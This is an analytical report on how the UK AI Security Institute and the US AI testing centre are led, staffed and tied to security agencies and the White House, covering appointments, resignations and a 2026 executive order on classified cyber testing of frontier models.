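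The institute would also assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. Its scientists have long experience with chemical and biological agents, so they can judge whether a chatbot's instructions would work, while a machine learning researcher may only be able to tell that the instructions look detailed. Another partner is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings government and universities together to study how AI affects national security.

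Partnerships with intelligence agencies give the institute knowledge it couldn't get by hiring people at £145,000 a year. The government has published little about how these partnerships work day to day, including how often the teams meet and how much intelligence reaches the people who design tests.

### TRAINS and the executive order of June 2026

The US centre's main link with the security agencies is a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The Biden administration created it in November 2024 with members from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The centre convenes the taskforce, whose experts regularly give feedback on the centre's evaluations. This lets the centre, a small civilian body, use the knowledge of nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies without employing their staff.

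Under this arrangement, the technical centre runs the tests and the security agencies advise. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, instead gave the security side the leading role in cyber testing. It gave three departments 60 days to set up the classified cyber assessments: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cyber security agency. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, among others. The order doesn't mention the US centre by name.

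A model above the threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". Before deciding, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cyber security agency. Nobody from Commerce is on this second list. Read literally, the text lets the NSA's director choose the threshold but leaves unclear who judges each model. The Federation of American Scientists interprets the text as letting the director judge individual models too, which is probably what the White House intended.

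Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on meets the definition. If it does, they can grant the 30 days of early access and help the government choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. The order requires protection for the companies' confidential information and intellectual property. It also rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

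Trump told the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide whether a developer learns why its model crossed the threshold and whether the centre's uncleared staff learn anything.

By late August the NSA was taking a key role in the programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wouldn't identify the participating companies. The headline's aim of access to all models goes well beyond the order, which gives the government early access only to covered models whose developers choose to take part.

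Some administration officials thought the order assigned a new group work the centre was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power. Duplication is arguably reasonable, since the NSA knows far more about real cyber attacks and can use evidence that a civilian body can't. But the centre already had testing experience and working relationships with the developers, which a new process would need time to match.

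### The move from safety to security

Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed the British institute, presented the change as a clarification. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's staff were scientists who studied the most serious risks, and that they didn't police free speech or decide what counts as bias. He said in the accompanying press release that the institute's work wouldn't change.

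Supporters of the turn to security can argue that it gives institutes better knowledge of threats. An institute that tests whether a model can hack a company needs to know what real hackers are doing, and the NCSC is better placed to tell it than any university. That need has grown, with Andy Burnham telling a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

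The focus on security also gives the institute standing in government. Ministers are used to acting on warnings from national security officials, and a prime minister is less likely to cut a body that helps protect the country from attack. Burnham relied heavily on the institute's advice when he called for international limits on AI that month. That doesn't prove the new name mattered, since Sunak had also taken a close interest in the institute when "safety" was still in its name.

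Critics think the institute's remit has narrowed. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted Beaumont's appointment as a further step towards defence and away from the institute's original purpose. The government said that the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. People harmed by a biased model, for example by losing a job or a loan, now have to look to other public bodies for help.

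The British remit, however, has stayed broader than the new name suggests. Kyle's list of research subjects included the possibility that AI could undermine human control, and the institute has since published work on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. Its letter to Burnham in November 2026 was about AI systems that might improve themselves faster than people could oversee them, a classic safety concern that doesn't require a terrorist or a hostile state.

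The narrowing is clearer in the US, where the classified process in Trump's order measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was very good at helping to make biological weapons but poor at hacking wouldn't count as a covered frontier model. The centre can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, but those tests don't trigger the order's process.

Secrecy is the more serious problem in both countries. UK AISI still publishes a good deal, while the White House reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its model assessments while officials put the order into effect. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot would help people planning an attack. But outside researchers can't find mistakes in tests they never see, and many of the institutes' own staff may not be able to either if the most important results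 go only to people with clearance.

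## Shared leadership at the UK institute

Whoever runs UK AISI has to judge whether a test result is sound and what the government should do about it. Few people can do both well, so the institute has divided its top jobs between researchers and officials since it opened. In June 2026 it tried to make the division equal by advertising for a Director and a Chief Research Officer to run it together. By the end of November it had two directors, neither of whom had come from AI research.

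### The first leadership team

The institute began with an outside chair, a civil service director and several senior researchers. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor and entrepreneur. The founding Director, Oliver Ilott, had previously led the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office, according to his government biography, *Ollie Ilott*. He had also worked on Brexit and the response to COVID-19. He wasn't an AI specialist, but he knew how to get decisions made in Downing Street. Henry de Zoete, then Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, led the creation of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

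The researchers came from AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, and Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield came from the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the Chief Technology Officer, had led OpenAI's work on governance. She left OpenAI in 2023 to take the post, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). But in May 2024 the AI Security Institute listed her appointment among its news since February, so she probably spent her first months there in another role.

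In March 2025, AISI had one Director, one Chief Technology Officer and three Research Directors, with Hogarth as chair. It didn't publish a formal division of powers between them. As the only Director, Ilott presumably made the final decision on most things inside the institute, while the researchers strongly influenced his decisions.

Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) describes his work as Research Director and later Chief Scientist as mainly advising. At first, he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80% of it was on broader questions across most of the research teams. In his first few days, colleagues asked him to check the technical details in the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024, and he could correct the wording without being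 the person who negotiated it.

Hogarth's power is less clear. A company's board can usually dismiss its chief executive, but UK AISI is part of a government department, and its Director answers to more senior officials and to ministers. AISI's *About* page describes the chair's experience in technology and investment but not what he can decide. The institute also has an advisory board whose members include Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine learning researcher. An outside chair can give frank advice and help recruit people who wouldn't answer a civil service advertisement, but there is no public sign that Hogarth could overrule the Director.

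### A new director from GCHQ

Ilott, the institute's founding Director, became interim director general for AI at DSIT in August 2025. His new responsibilities included both the institute and "AI opportunities", so he now oversaw the institute and also had to promote the technology it tested.

Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director. Beaumont started in September, but the appointment became public in October, after a news site asked the institute about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He came closer than Ilott to combining the two kinds of experience. He had led an AI research lab and advised on security policy in London and Washington, and his government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, also lists crisis leadership during major terrorist attacks. He stayed for almost a year before returning to GCHQ.

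His career suggests that one person can sometimes do both parts of the job. But there can't be many such people, and an intelligence agency with its own AI problems will usually want to keep them.

### Jade Leung's two jobs

Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and stayed on as the institute's Chief Technology Officer. The government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), said she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute. As adviser, she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

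This gave the institute's research a very short route to the prime minister. A finding would normally pass from a research team to the Director, then to the director general and a minister, before it reached him, but Leung could raise it at her next meeting with him. But the arrangement complicated the chain of command. As Chief Technology Officer she presumably worked under Beaumont, while as adviser she answered to people several levels above him. If Leung and Beaumont had disagreed about how serious a result was, she could have given the prime minister her own view without asking Beaumont. There is no public evidence that this happened.

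The adviser's job was also much broader than AI safety. The government wanted Leung to help the country benefit from AI and to support economic growth. When she left, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK. An adviser who works on both the benefits and the risks may give more balanced advice than one who sees only the risks. But a worrying test result at the institute could have made her work as adviser harder. She also had less time for the institute just as its founding Director was leaving.

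Jade Leung gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The announcement describes them as "full-time roles", although she had been dividing her time between them. She became Vice-Chair of the institute and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, which promotes AI in the public sector, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. She therefore still works on both safety and adoption, but no longer runs the institute's technology.

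The Cabinet Office said the prime minister would get a new AI adviser "in due course". It didn't mention a new Chief Technology Officer or explain what a Vice-Chair does.

### The co-leader design

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised a leadership structure in which the Director leads on policy, national security and operations, and the Chief Research Officer leads on scientific direction, technical capability and research impact. The two share responsibility for strategy, delivery and reputation.

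This would have raised the researchers' formal standing. Irving and Leung had influence, but the institute had only one Director, and he was an official. The Chief Research Officer would have the same rank as the Director and a much higher salary. Recruitment was probably one reason for the change, since someone who already leads a large research group might not want to leave it to become an official's deputy.

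The two posts were also less equal in length. The AI Security Institute expected its Director to stay for at least three years but asked its Chief Research Officer for only one, though neither period is legally binding. A one-year commitment makes the job easier to accept for a researcher who plans to return to a company or university. But a Director who serves three years could work with two or three research chiefs in that time, and would know the ministers, the budget and the reasons for past decisions better than each new arrival. The Director may therefore have more influence in practice, despite their equal rank.

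Two equal leaders need someone above them who can settle a disagreement. Neither advertisement names that person, but both give Ilott's office as the contact for the vacancy. By then he was director general for emerging technology and AI, so both leaders would probably have reported to him.

### Who would decide

The division of duties becomes less clear when a decision involves both science and government. Suppose the institute finds that a new model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, and the developer objects that the test questions were flawed. The Chief Research Officer would decide whether the method was sound, since the advertisement makes that person "personally accountable" for the institute's scientific and technical impact.

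It is much less clear who would decide what to tell ministers while the argument continued. The Chief Research Officer might want two more weeks to repeat the test, but the Director might have to brief a minister the next morning. The Director's job, as advertised, includes working with the Chief Research Officer so that advice rests on "robust technical understanding", but the advertisement doesn't cover what happens if they can't agree. Both jobs also include advising ministers, so the Chief Research Officer could tell a minister that the result wasn't ready on the same day that the Director recommended acting on it.

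If the institute had £3 million to spend on either a cyber test or a biology experiment, the Chief Research Officer would choose, because that post decides the technical focus. If the choice were between the biology experiment and better security for the institute's computers, both leaders would have a reasonable claim to the money, because the Director is responsible for security and public money and the Chief Research Officer is responsible for technical capability. Neither post's advertisement names a budget holder. A very large or unusual commitment would probably go above both of them, because the most senior official in a British government department answers to Parliament for its spending.

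The two jobs overlap most in public statements. The Chief Research Officer is supposed to represent the institute "publicly at the highest levels", and the Director to represent the UK internationally. Both deal with frontier developers. If a company refused to share a model, the Director might want to stay quiet and negotiate, while the Chief Research Officer might think that silence would mislead people who assumed the institute had tested it. They would share responsibility for the damage to the institute's reputation either way.

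In practice, the institute's two leaders may not have the final say on sensitive statements. After the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded for the government, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The prime minister asked the institute to publish its November letter to him about the growing risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street.

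The institute sometimes makes its own public statements on delicate subjects. In a letter it published in September, the institute said that, according to Anthropic, only organisations in the US could use Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported. It isn't clear whether a minister approved the letter first.

### Who took the jobs

De Zoete became Director in August 2026. His background is not clearly that of a researcher or an official. Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that he worked for the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013 as a special adviser, a type of political appointee. He was then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to leave the European Union, and later founded companies that helped people save money on household bills.

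De Zoete's job as Sunak's AI adviser was a civil service post, and he returned to the civil service in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. DSIT wouldn't say whether it had advertised the part-time post, but it told Trendall's publication that the appointment followed the recruitment rules. It isn't clear whether he won the June competition for Director or got the job another way. He knew the institute and had worked closely with ministers. A Labour government also evidently trusted him despite his Conservative past, which may help the institute if the government changes again.

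Nate Burnikell, who became Chief Strategy Officer at the same time, is the career official of the pair. He had been at the institute from the beginning, although UKTN wrote that both men would "join" it. His government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, says that he was Head of Safety in the 2023 taskforce and most recently Deputy Director of the institute's Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams. He had entered government through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds and then the civil service's graduate scheme, and had worked on COVID-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees.

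No Chief Research Officer had been publicly announced by the end of November, and the post was probably still empty. The institute may have been looking for a candidate, or waiting for one to get a visa and other approvals. It may also have dropped the post and made Burnikell the second head instead. This last explanation best fits the November letter, which de Zoete and Burnikell sent as the institute's "Directors".

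However, Burnikell isn't simply the Chief Research Officer under another title. His biography doesn't mention the original frontier AI research that the job required.

The more senior post may not have been vacant when the AI Security Institute called for possible research directors in October. Research directors have a lower rank and salary, as the institute's *Research Director* (2025) advertisement shows, and it has had several at once.

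The changes since March 2025 add up to a large loss of senior technical staff:

| Post | March 2025 | June 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth | No change announced; Jade Leung is Vice-Chair |
| Director | Oliver Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete |
| Second head | None | Chief Research Officer advertised | Nate Burnikell, Chief Strategy Officer |
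| Chief Technology Officer | Jade Leung | Jade Leung | No successor announced |
| Chief Scientist | None listed | Geoffrey Irving | No successor announced |
| Research directors | Geoffrey Irving, Yarin Gal, Chris Summerfield | Chris Summerfield | Inviting interest in October |

Of the four senior researchers listed in 2025, Gal had left by mid-2026, Irving had announced that he would leave and continue only as an adviser, and Leung moved to the vice-chair's role in the autumn. Summerfield was still Research Director in June. The workstream leads, and Summerfield if he is still there, presumably now make many of the scientific decisions, with Burnikell choosing between their proposals. Burnikell already did something similar as head of the research unit, so the change may be smaller than the departures suggest.

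### One head or two

Two leaders with different backgrounds can each notice mistakes that the other would miss. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts at a cyber attack, and its successor in 60%. An official might tell a minister that the danger has doubled. A researcher would first ask whether the testers gave the second model better tools or more time. But the researcher might not realise that the minister is about to sign an agreement with the developer and needs a two-page note today more than a full report in three weeks. Irving remembered meetings of experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service as some of his favourite experiences at the institute.

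Mixed meetings don't require two heads, though. The institute could get the same knowledge from one Director with a strong chief scientist, which is roughly what it had until 2026. It grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over about two years, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's profile of one of the institute's strategy officials. For nearly all of that time it had a single Director. Irving also thought that friction with the rest of government had mostly fallen, because good results earned the institute more freedom. This growth and freedom suggest that researchers could do well there without one of them being joint head, though they don't prove that the institute's decisions were good.

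Equal rank adds protection when the two sides disagree. A Director can overrule a chief scientist and send ministers a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but a co-leader is much harder to overrule. This protection would be most valuable when a finding is politically inconvenient, such as one that threatens a deal that ministers want with an AI company.

Shared leadership makes it harder to say who is responsible. If a flawed test result reached the prime minister, the Chief Research Officer would have been accountable for the science and the Director for the institute's systems of assurance, and each could reasonably blame the other. The two could also deadlock, particularly when a developer plans to release a model within days and the institute has to say something before then. A developer that got an unwelcome answer from the Chief Research Officer could also try the Director,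 who has the job of keeping it cooperative.

The institute could easily fix most of these problems by writing down which leader decides each type of question and who settles disputes between them. In June, Ilott was the obvious person to settle disputes, but the government abolished his department in July, and it isn't clear who has that role now.

The case for two heads is good when one of them is a researcher, because the main benefit is having someone at the top who can't be persuaded to drop a sound result or accept a weak one. The case is weaker for Burnikell and de Zoete, who signed the November letter. Burnikell has managed the institute's researchers long enough to know whose judgement to trust, which is a real advantage over an official from elsewhere. But if the best of those researchers disagree about a result, neither he nor de Zoete has the research background to work out who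 is right.

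## Appointment and removal of leaders at the US centre

The US centre formally has a single director and a simple chain of command. Two directors left within three months in 2026, and the centre has had no permanent director since July. By October, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited two White House officials to help run it.

### The chain of command

The president nominates the Commerce Secretary and the director of NIST, the agency within the Commerce Department that contains the centre. The Senate confirms both, and the president can dismiss either. Both posts are political, though presidents usually choose a scientist or engineer for NIST. Howard Lutnick, a former Wall Street chief executive, is the Commerce Secretary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became NIST's director on 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop*. NIST had previously gone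 more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director.

The centre's director reports to NIST's director and doesn't need Senate confirmation, so the Commerce Department can fill the job quickly. It can also remove a director quickly. Senior federal executives hold either career appointments, which follow a merit competition and give some protection against dismissal, or political ones, which a department can end at any time. When Commerce confirmed the centre's changes of director in 2026, it didn't say which kind of appointment the directors held. The difference may not have mattered much, because a department can remove even a career executive fairly easily during the probationary first year.

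The department created the centre in 2023 and renamed it in 2025, both times without a specific law from Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants a law that would make the centre a permanent unit within NIST, according to MeriTalk. Such a law would make the centre harder to close or move, but the department could still dismiss the director unless Congress also limited the grounds for dismissal.

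### The 2024 team

The Biden administration chose leaders from politics, the career civil service and AI research. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, came from the White House, where she had advised the president on economic policy and helped write his 2023 executive order on AI. From February 2024 she managed the institute and coordinated its work with the rest of the government.

Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had worked at NIST for more than two decades. She had led its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, and she ran the institute's main technical programmes.

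Paul Christiano became head of AI safety in April 2024. He had led a team at OpenAI on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His job at the institute was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. Some NIST staff reportedly objected to his appointment.

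The US arrangement was close to the British one at the time, with a director who knew how the centre of government worked and researchers who ran the science. But Kelly's position was less secure than that of her British counterpart, Oliver Ilott, a career official who stayed when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. Kelly had come from President Biden's staff, and his party lost the election that year. She announced her departure in February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the executive order on AI that she had worked on.

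The job changed after she left. When Lutnick renamed the institute that June, the U.S. Department of Commerce described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick also complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The next director would have to win developers' trust while working for a Secretary who was suspicious of the institute's past.

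### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. Like Christiano, he had studied alignment. At OpenAI he led experiments on whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, a question relevant to testing systems that may outperform their testers.

Burns held the post for four days. Ian Duncan reported in the Washington Post that the White House had pushed him out, according to the newsletter summary Ben's Bites' *Sources*. The Post did not name its sources. MeriTalk, relaying the Post's story, said Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

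The department's own explanation was vaguer. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that Commerce had decided to move in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal. Mitchell wrote that Commerce had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still in "the onboarding process". The Daily Signal corrected an earlier version of the article, which had said that Burns would leave the centre.

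The two accounts are easy to reconcile, since a new employee spends most of the first four days on paperwork and introductions, but they give different impressions. The word "onboarding" makes the episode sound like a late change of plan, whereas the Associated Press later wrote that the department had hired a director and fired him within days.

The reported reason is plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". But the government hadn't cut all ties to Anthropic. Mitchell noted a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, one of the company's most powerful models.

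It is odd that the White House would only "realise" later where Burns had worked. Anthropic was his latest employer, so the Commerce officials who picked him must have known. If the Post's account is right, they either didn't tell the White House or didn't expect it to object. Either way, two parts of the administration failed to agree on a sensitive appointment before making it.

### Chris Fall

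Fall, a scientist and government manager but not an AI researcher, took over in late April. He had a doctorate in neuroscience, an engineering degree and an MBA, and had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. He had also worked at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. A Commerce spokesman said Fall would bring "the scientific leadership needed" to evaluate frontier models.

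Fall's three months at the centre included a dispute with Anthropic. In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on the company that cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fall reportedly handled talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, and Lutnick lifted the controls two to three weeks later. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in a favourable result, but its statement shows that the centre's technical staff had a part in the dispute.

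Fall resigned on 20 July. Johnson wrote in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department confirmed his departure but gave no details about the circumstances. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

Raman had been in office for only three weeks, so the search must have begun almost as soon as he arrived, if not before. That gives the official's account some support. But in April the department had announced Fall as the centre's "next Director", without calling him interim or acting, whereas the British government described Adam Beaumont as UK AISI's interim director. Fall may have privately agreed to a short stay, or the official may have been trying to make an awkward resignation look planned.

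NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* pointed to another possible reason for Fall's departure. That month, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and the centre wasn't among the named participants. NDTV thought that the centre had been left out of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions. This is weak evidence about why Fall left. The Commerce Department was a participant, and the White House may have seen no need to list one of the department's units separately. Johnson also wrote that the White House had raised the centre's standing during the same period.

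Published counts of the turnover vary. MeriTalk counted two directors who resigned within three months, meaning Burns and Fall. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted three testing chiefs who left in about a year, but did not name the one besides Burns and Fall. That person could be Kelly, although she had left 17 months earlier.

### Who leads the centre now

Raman became acting director when Fall left, and the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November, 16 weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent director and that Raman was still doing both jobs.

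Raman is well qualified to judge scientific work in general. But he also runs all of NIST, whose thousands of employees work on subjects from atomic clocks to building safety, so he can't give the centre as much attention as a full-time director could. An acting director may also hesitate to start a two-year research programme or challenge the White House when a successor could arrive at any time.

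### White House management

Even while Fall was in the job, several people with more power were involved in AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described how they handled the Anthropic dispute in June. Lutnick signed the export controls. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington, and so was Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough.

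On 12 October, the technology news site The Information reported, citing its sources, that Lutnick had six months earlier invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the centre. The site also reported that three of the centre's senior officials, whom it didn't name, would now move to the White House and report to the two men. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, but their texts are almost identical, so they don't confirm it independently.

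| Claim | Who made it | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Raman is acting director | Commerce spokesperson, July | On the record |
| Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre | Unnamed senior Commerce official, to The Information | None on the record |
| Three senior officials will move to the White House | Unnamed White House official, to The Information | None on the record |
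| The centre's officials should report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, to the Associated Press | The White House didn't answer specific questions |

The Associated Press account supports the general picture, because its two former officials were apparently not The Information's sources, but it doesn't confirm the invitation or the move. An informal reporting line could mean a weekly phone call, while moving three senior people would change who supervises their daily work.

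Two events in June are also consistent with the White House having a role in managing the centre. Cairncross was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Giving that instruction would have been harder for someone with no role in managing the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, also seems to have thought that the White House was in charge. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre continue its work and publish where possible. He sent Lutnick only a copy and did not list Fall or NIST's director as recipients.

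Six months before the October report was mid-April, around the time Burns lost the job. Lutnick may have invited the two men in because of the trouble over Burns, or they may have been involved in removing him. The timing fits either explanation, but no source connects the two events.

The arrangement was out of date by late November. The Pentagon's chief information officer had replaced Cairncross, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, but it isn't clear whether his successor took over his role at the centre. Trump had also announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI.

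Clayton's force gives another senior official a claim on the centre's results. By December the government was meeting AI companies about a voluntary self-policing accord that they had signed in September. The companies want an independent compliance committee to meet by the end of January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The centre's staff could help verify what the companies tell that committee, but by November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the accord.

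### The argument for moving testers closer

The administration argues that the people who test models should work near the people who make decisions about them. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the centre's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

The Anthropic dispute gives this argument some support. Suppose the centre had found that Fable 5's safeguards failed in one test out of five. Lutnick would have needed that result to decide on export controls, Bessent to advise banks, and Cairncross to warn the companies that run power grids. If the result had gone through NIST and the Commerce Department first, Bessent and Cairncross could have spent days relying on rumours or the company's own claims. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute that often criticises the administration,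 called the ban on foreign users that resulted from the dispute "chaotic".

The Associated Press reported that some people also think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs both because it is small. Britain had a similar link while Jade Leung worked for both the prime minister and UK AISI.

Critics worry that officials close to the president could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a test result. But the order to stop publishing makes an alteration harder to detect, because outsiders can't compare the testers' findings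 with the administration's account of them.

The White House's argument supports sharing results quickly more than it supports moving the people who produce them. The centre could send every urgent finding to Commerce, the Treasury and the White House on the same day, with one of its researchers available to answer questions. Moving three senior officials out of a small organisation could leave its testers with nobody experienced to check their work. It could also leave those officials answering to both Raman and the White House, with no clear rule about whose instructions come first.

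### Did political control drive out technical leaders?

Among these leadership changes, Burns's case best fits the view that political officials drove out technical ones. If the Post's sources are right, the White House removed a capable AI researcher for a reason unrelated to his ability to run tests.

Still, the reported objection was to his former employer, not to his being a researcher, and a lawyer from Anthropic would probably have met the same resistance. The department could also have had a legitimate concern about putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing the company's models, but its public explanation didn't mention a conflict of interest.

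The other departures fit less well. Kelly came from White House policy work, and political appointees routinely leave when the presidency changes party. Fall was a scientist, but no one has documented why he resigned. His temporary successor is an engineer. The administration has kept people with scientific training in charge of the centre, but it lost the only director it chose who had worked on frontier AI.

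Political officials have been leaving quickly too. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two technology investors who shaped Trump's early AI policy, gave up their White House jobs in the first half of 2026. Cairncross had left office by November. Thomas Lind, his head of policy, planned to leave in June, which Axios described as a further loss of technical expertise. With this much turnover, a technical director could lose the job just because the people who supported the appointment had left.

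Political attention also brought the centre more work. The testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came in May, when the White House was becoming more concerned about the risks of powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements expanded the centre's access to unreleased models, which suggests that the administration did not only want to weaken it.

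Money is another possible cause. Federal pay limits make it hard to attract an AI researcher whatever the White House does. CIO Dive reported that proposed budget cuts and the loss of key staff had already raised doubts about NIST's capacity when Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025. These problems might explain why the director's job stayed empty after July, but not why Burns lost it after he had accepted the salary.

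Political control is most likely to have a lasting effect on who applies. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a large share of the people qualified to direct the tests have worked for one of them. A candidate from one of these companies now has to consider whether the president's staff will still be on good terms with that company in six months. Someone with a well-paid job in San Francisco may decide the risk isn't worth taking, especially after seeing what happened to Burns.

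## How researchers and officials work in the same teams

Researchers and officials at UK AISI mostly meet in its research teams, called workstreams. Public evidence about how these teams work comes mainly from job advertisements and senior staff, some of whom have since left. Advertisements describe how the institute wants a job to work, and people who run an organisation or leave it on good terms tend to speak well of it. The New York Times watched the red team attack a chatbot in May 2026, but its article has little about how the team deals with officials. Anonymous answers to the annual Civil Service People Survey would be stronger evidence if there were separate results for the institute's researchers and officials.

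### Inside a workstream

The AI Security Institute's team on chemical and biological risks, known as Chem-Bio, has an unusually wide range of professions. The institute lists machine learning researchers and engineers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, policy specialists with long experience of the subject, and generalists.

Suppose this team wants to know whether a chatbot could help a beginner grow a dangerous bacterium. A bacteriologist knows where beginners usually go wrong, and a behavioural scientist can design a fair comparison between people who have the chatbot and people who don't. Engineers build the software that runs the model and records its answers. A policy specialist knows what the government already assumes about the threat, and can therefore tell which results would change its plans.

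Chem-Bio has several technical groups and a separate strategy and delivery group, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advertisement. The workstream lead oversees the technical plan and would manage the new researcher directly.

The red team also has specialised groups. One attacks the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing a model. Another looks for models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and a third tests the controls meant to stop an AI system from doing harm on its own. In summer 2026 the team planned to grow to more than 20 people and wanted an official to help it expand, according to the AI Security Institute's *Delivery Advisor, Red Team* advertisement.

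The AI Security Institute calls much of the work that officials do inside its research teams "strategy and delivery". Its *Strategy and Delivery Adviser* advertisement describes this as a profession "unique to AISI" that combines strategy, policy, project management and other functions. The adviser would join the cyber team, whose members came from places such as Meta, Amazon, the trading firm Jane Street and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The adviser would keep track of contractors, deal with the commercial, finance and legal teams, and explain the research to policymakers. Another advertisement, *Strategy and Delivery Advisor*, shows that the engineers who build the institute's research software also have advisers.

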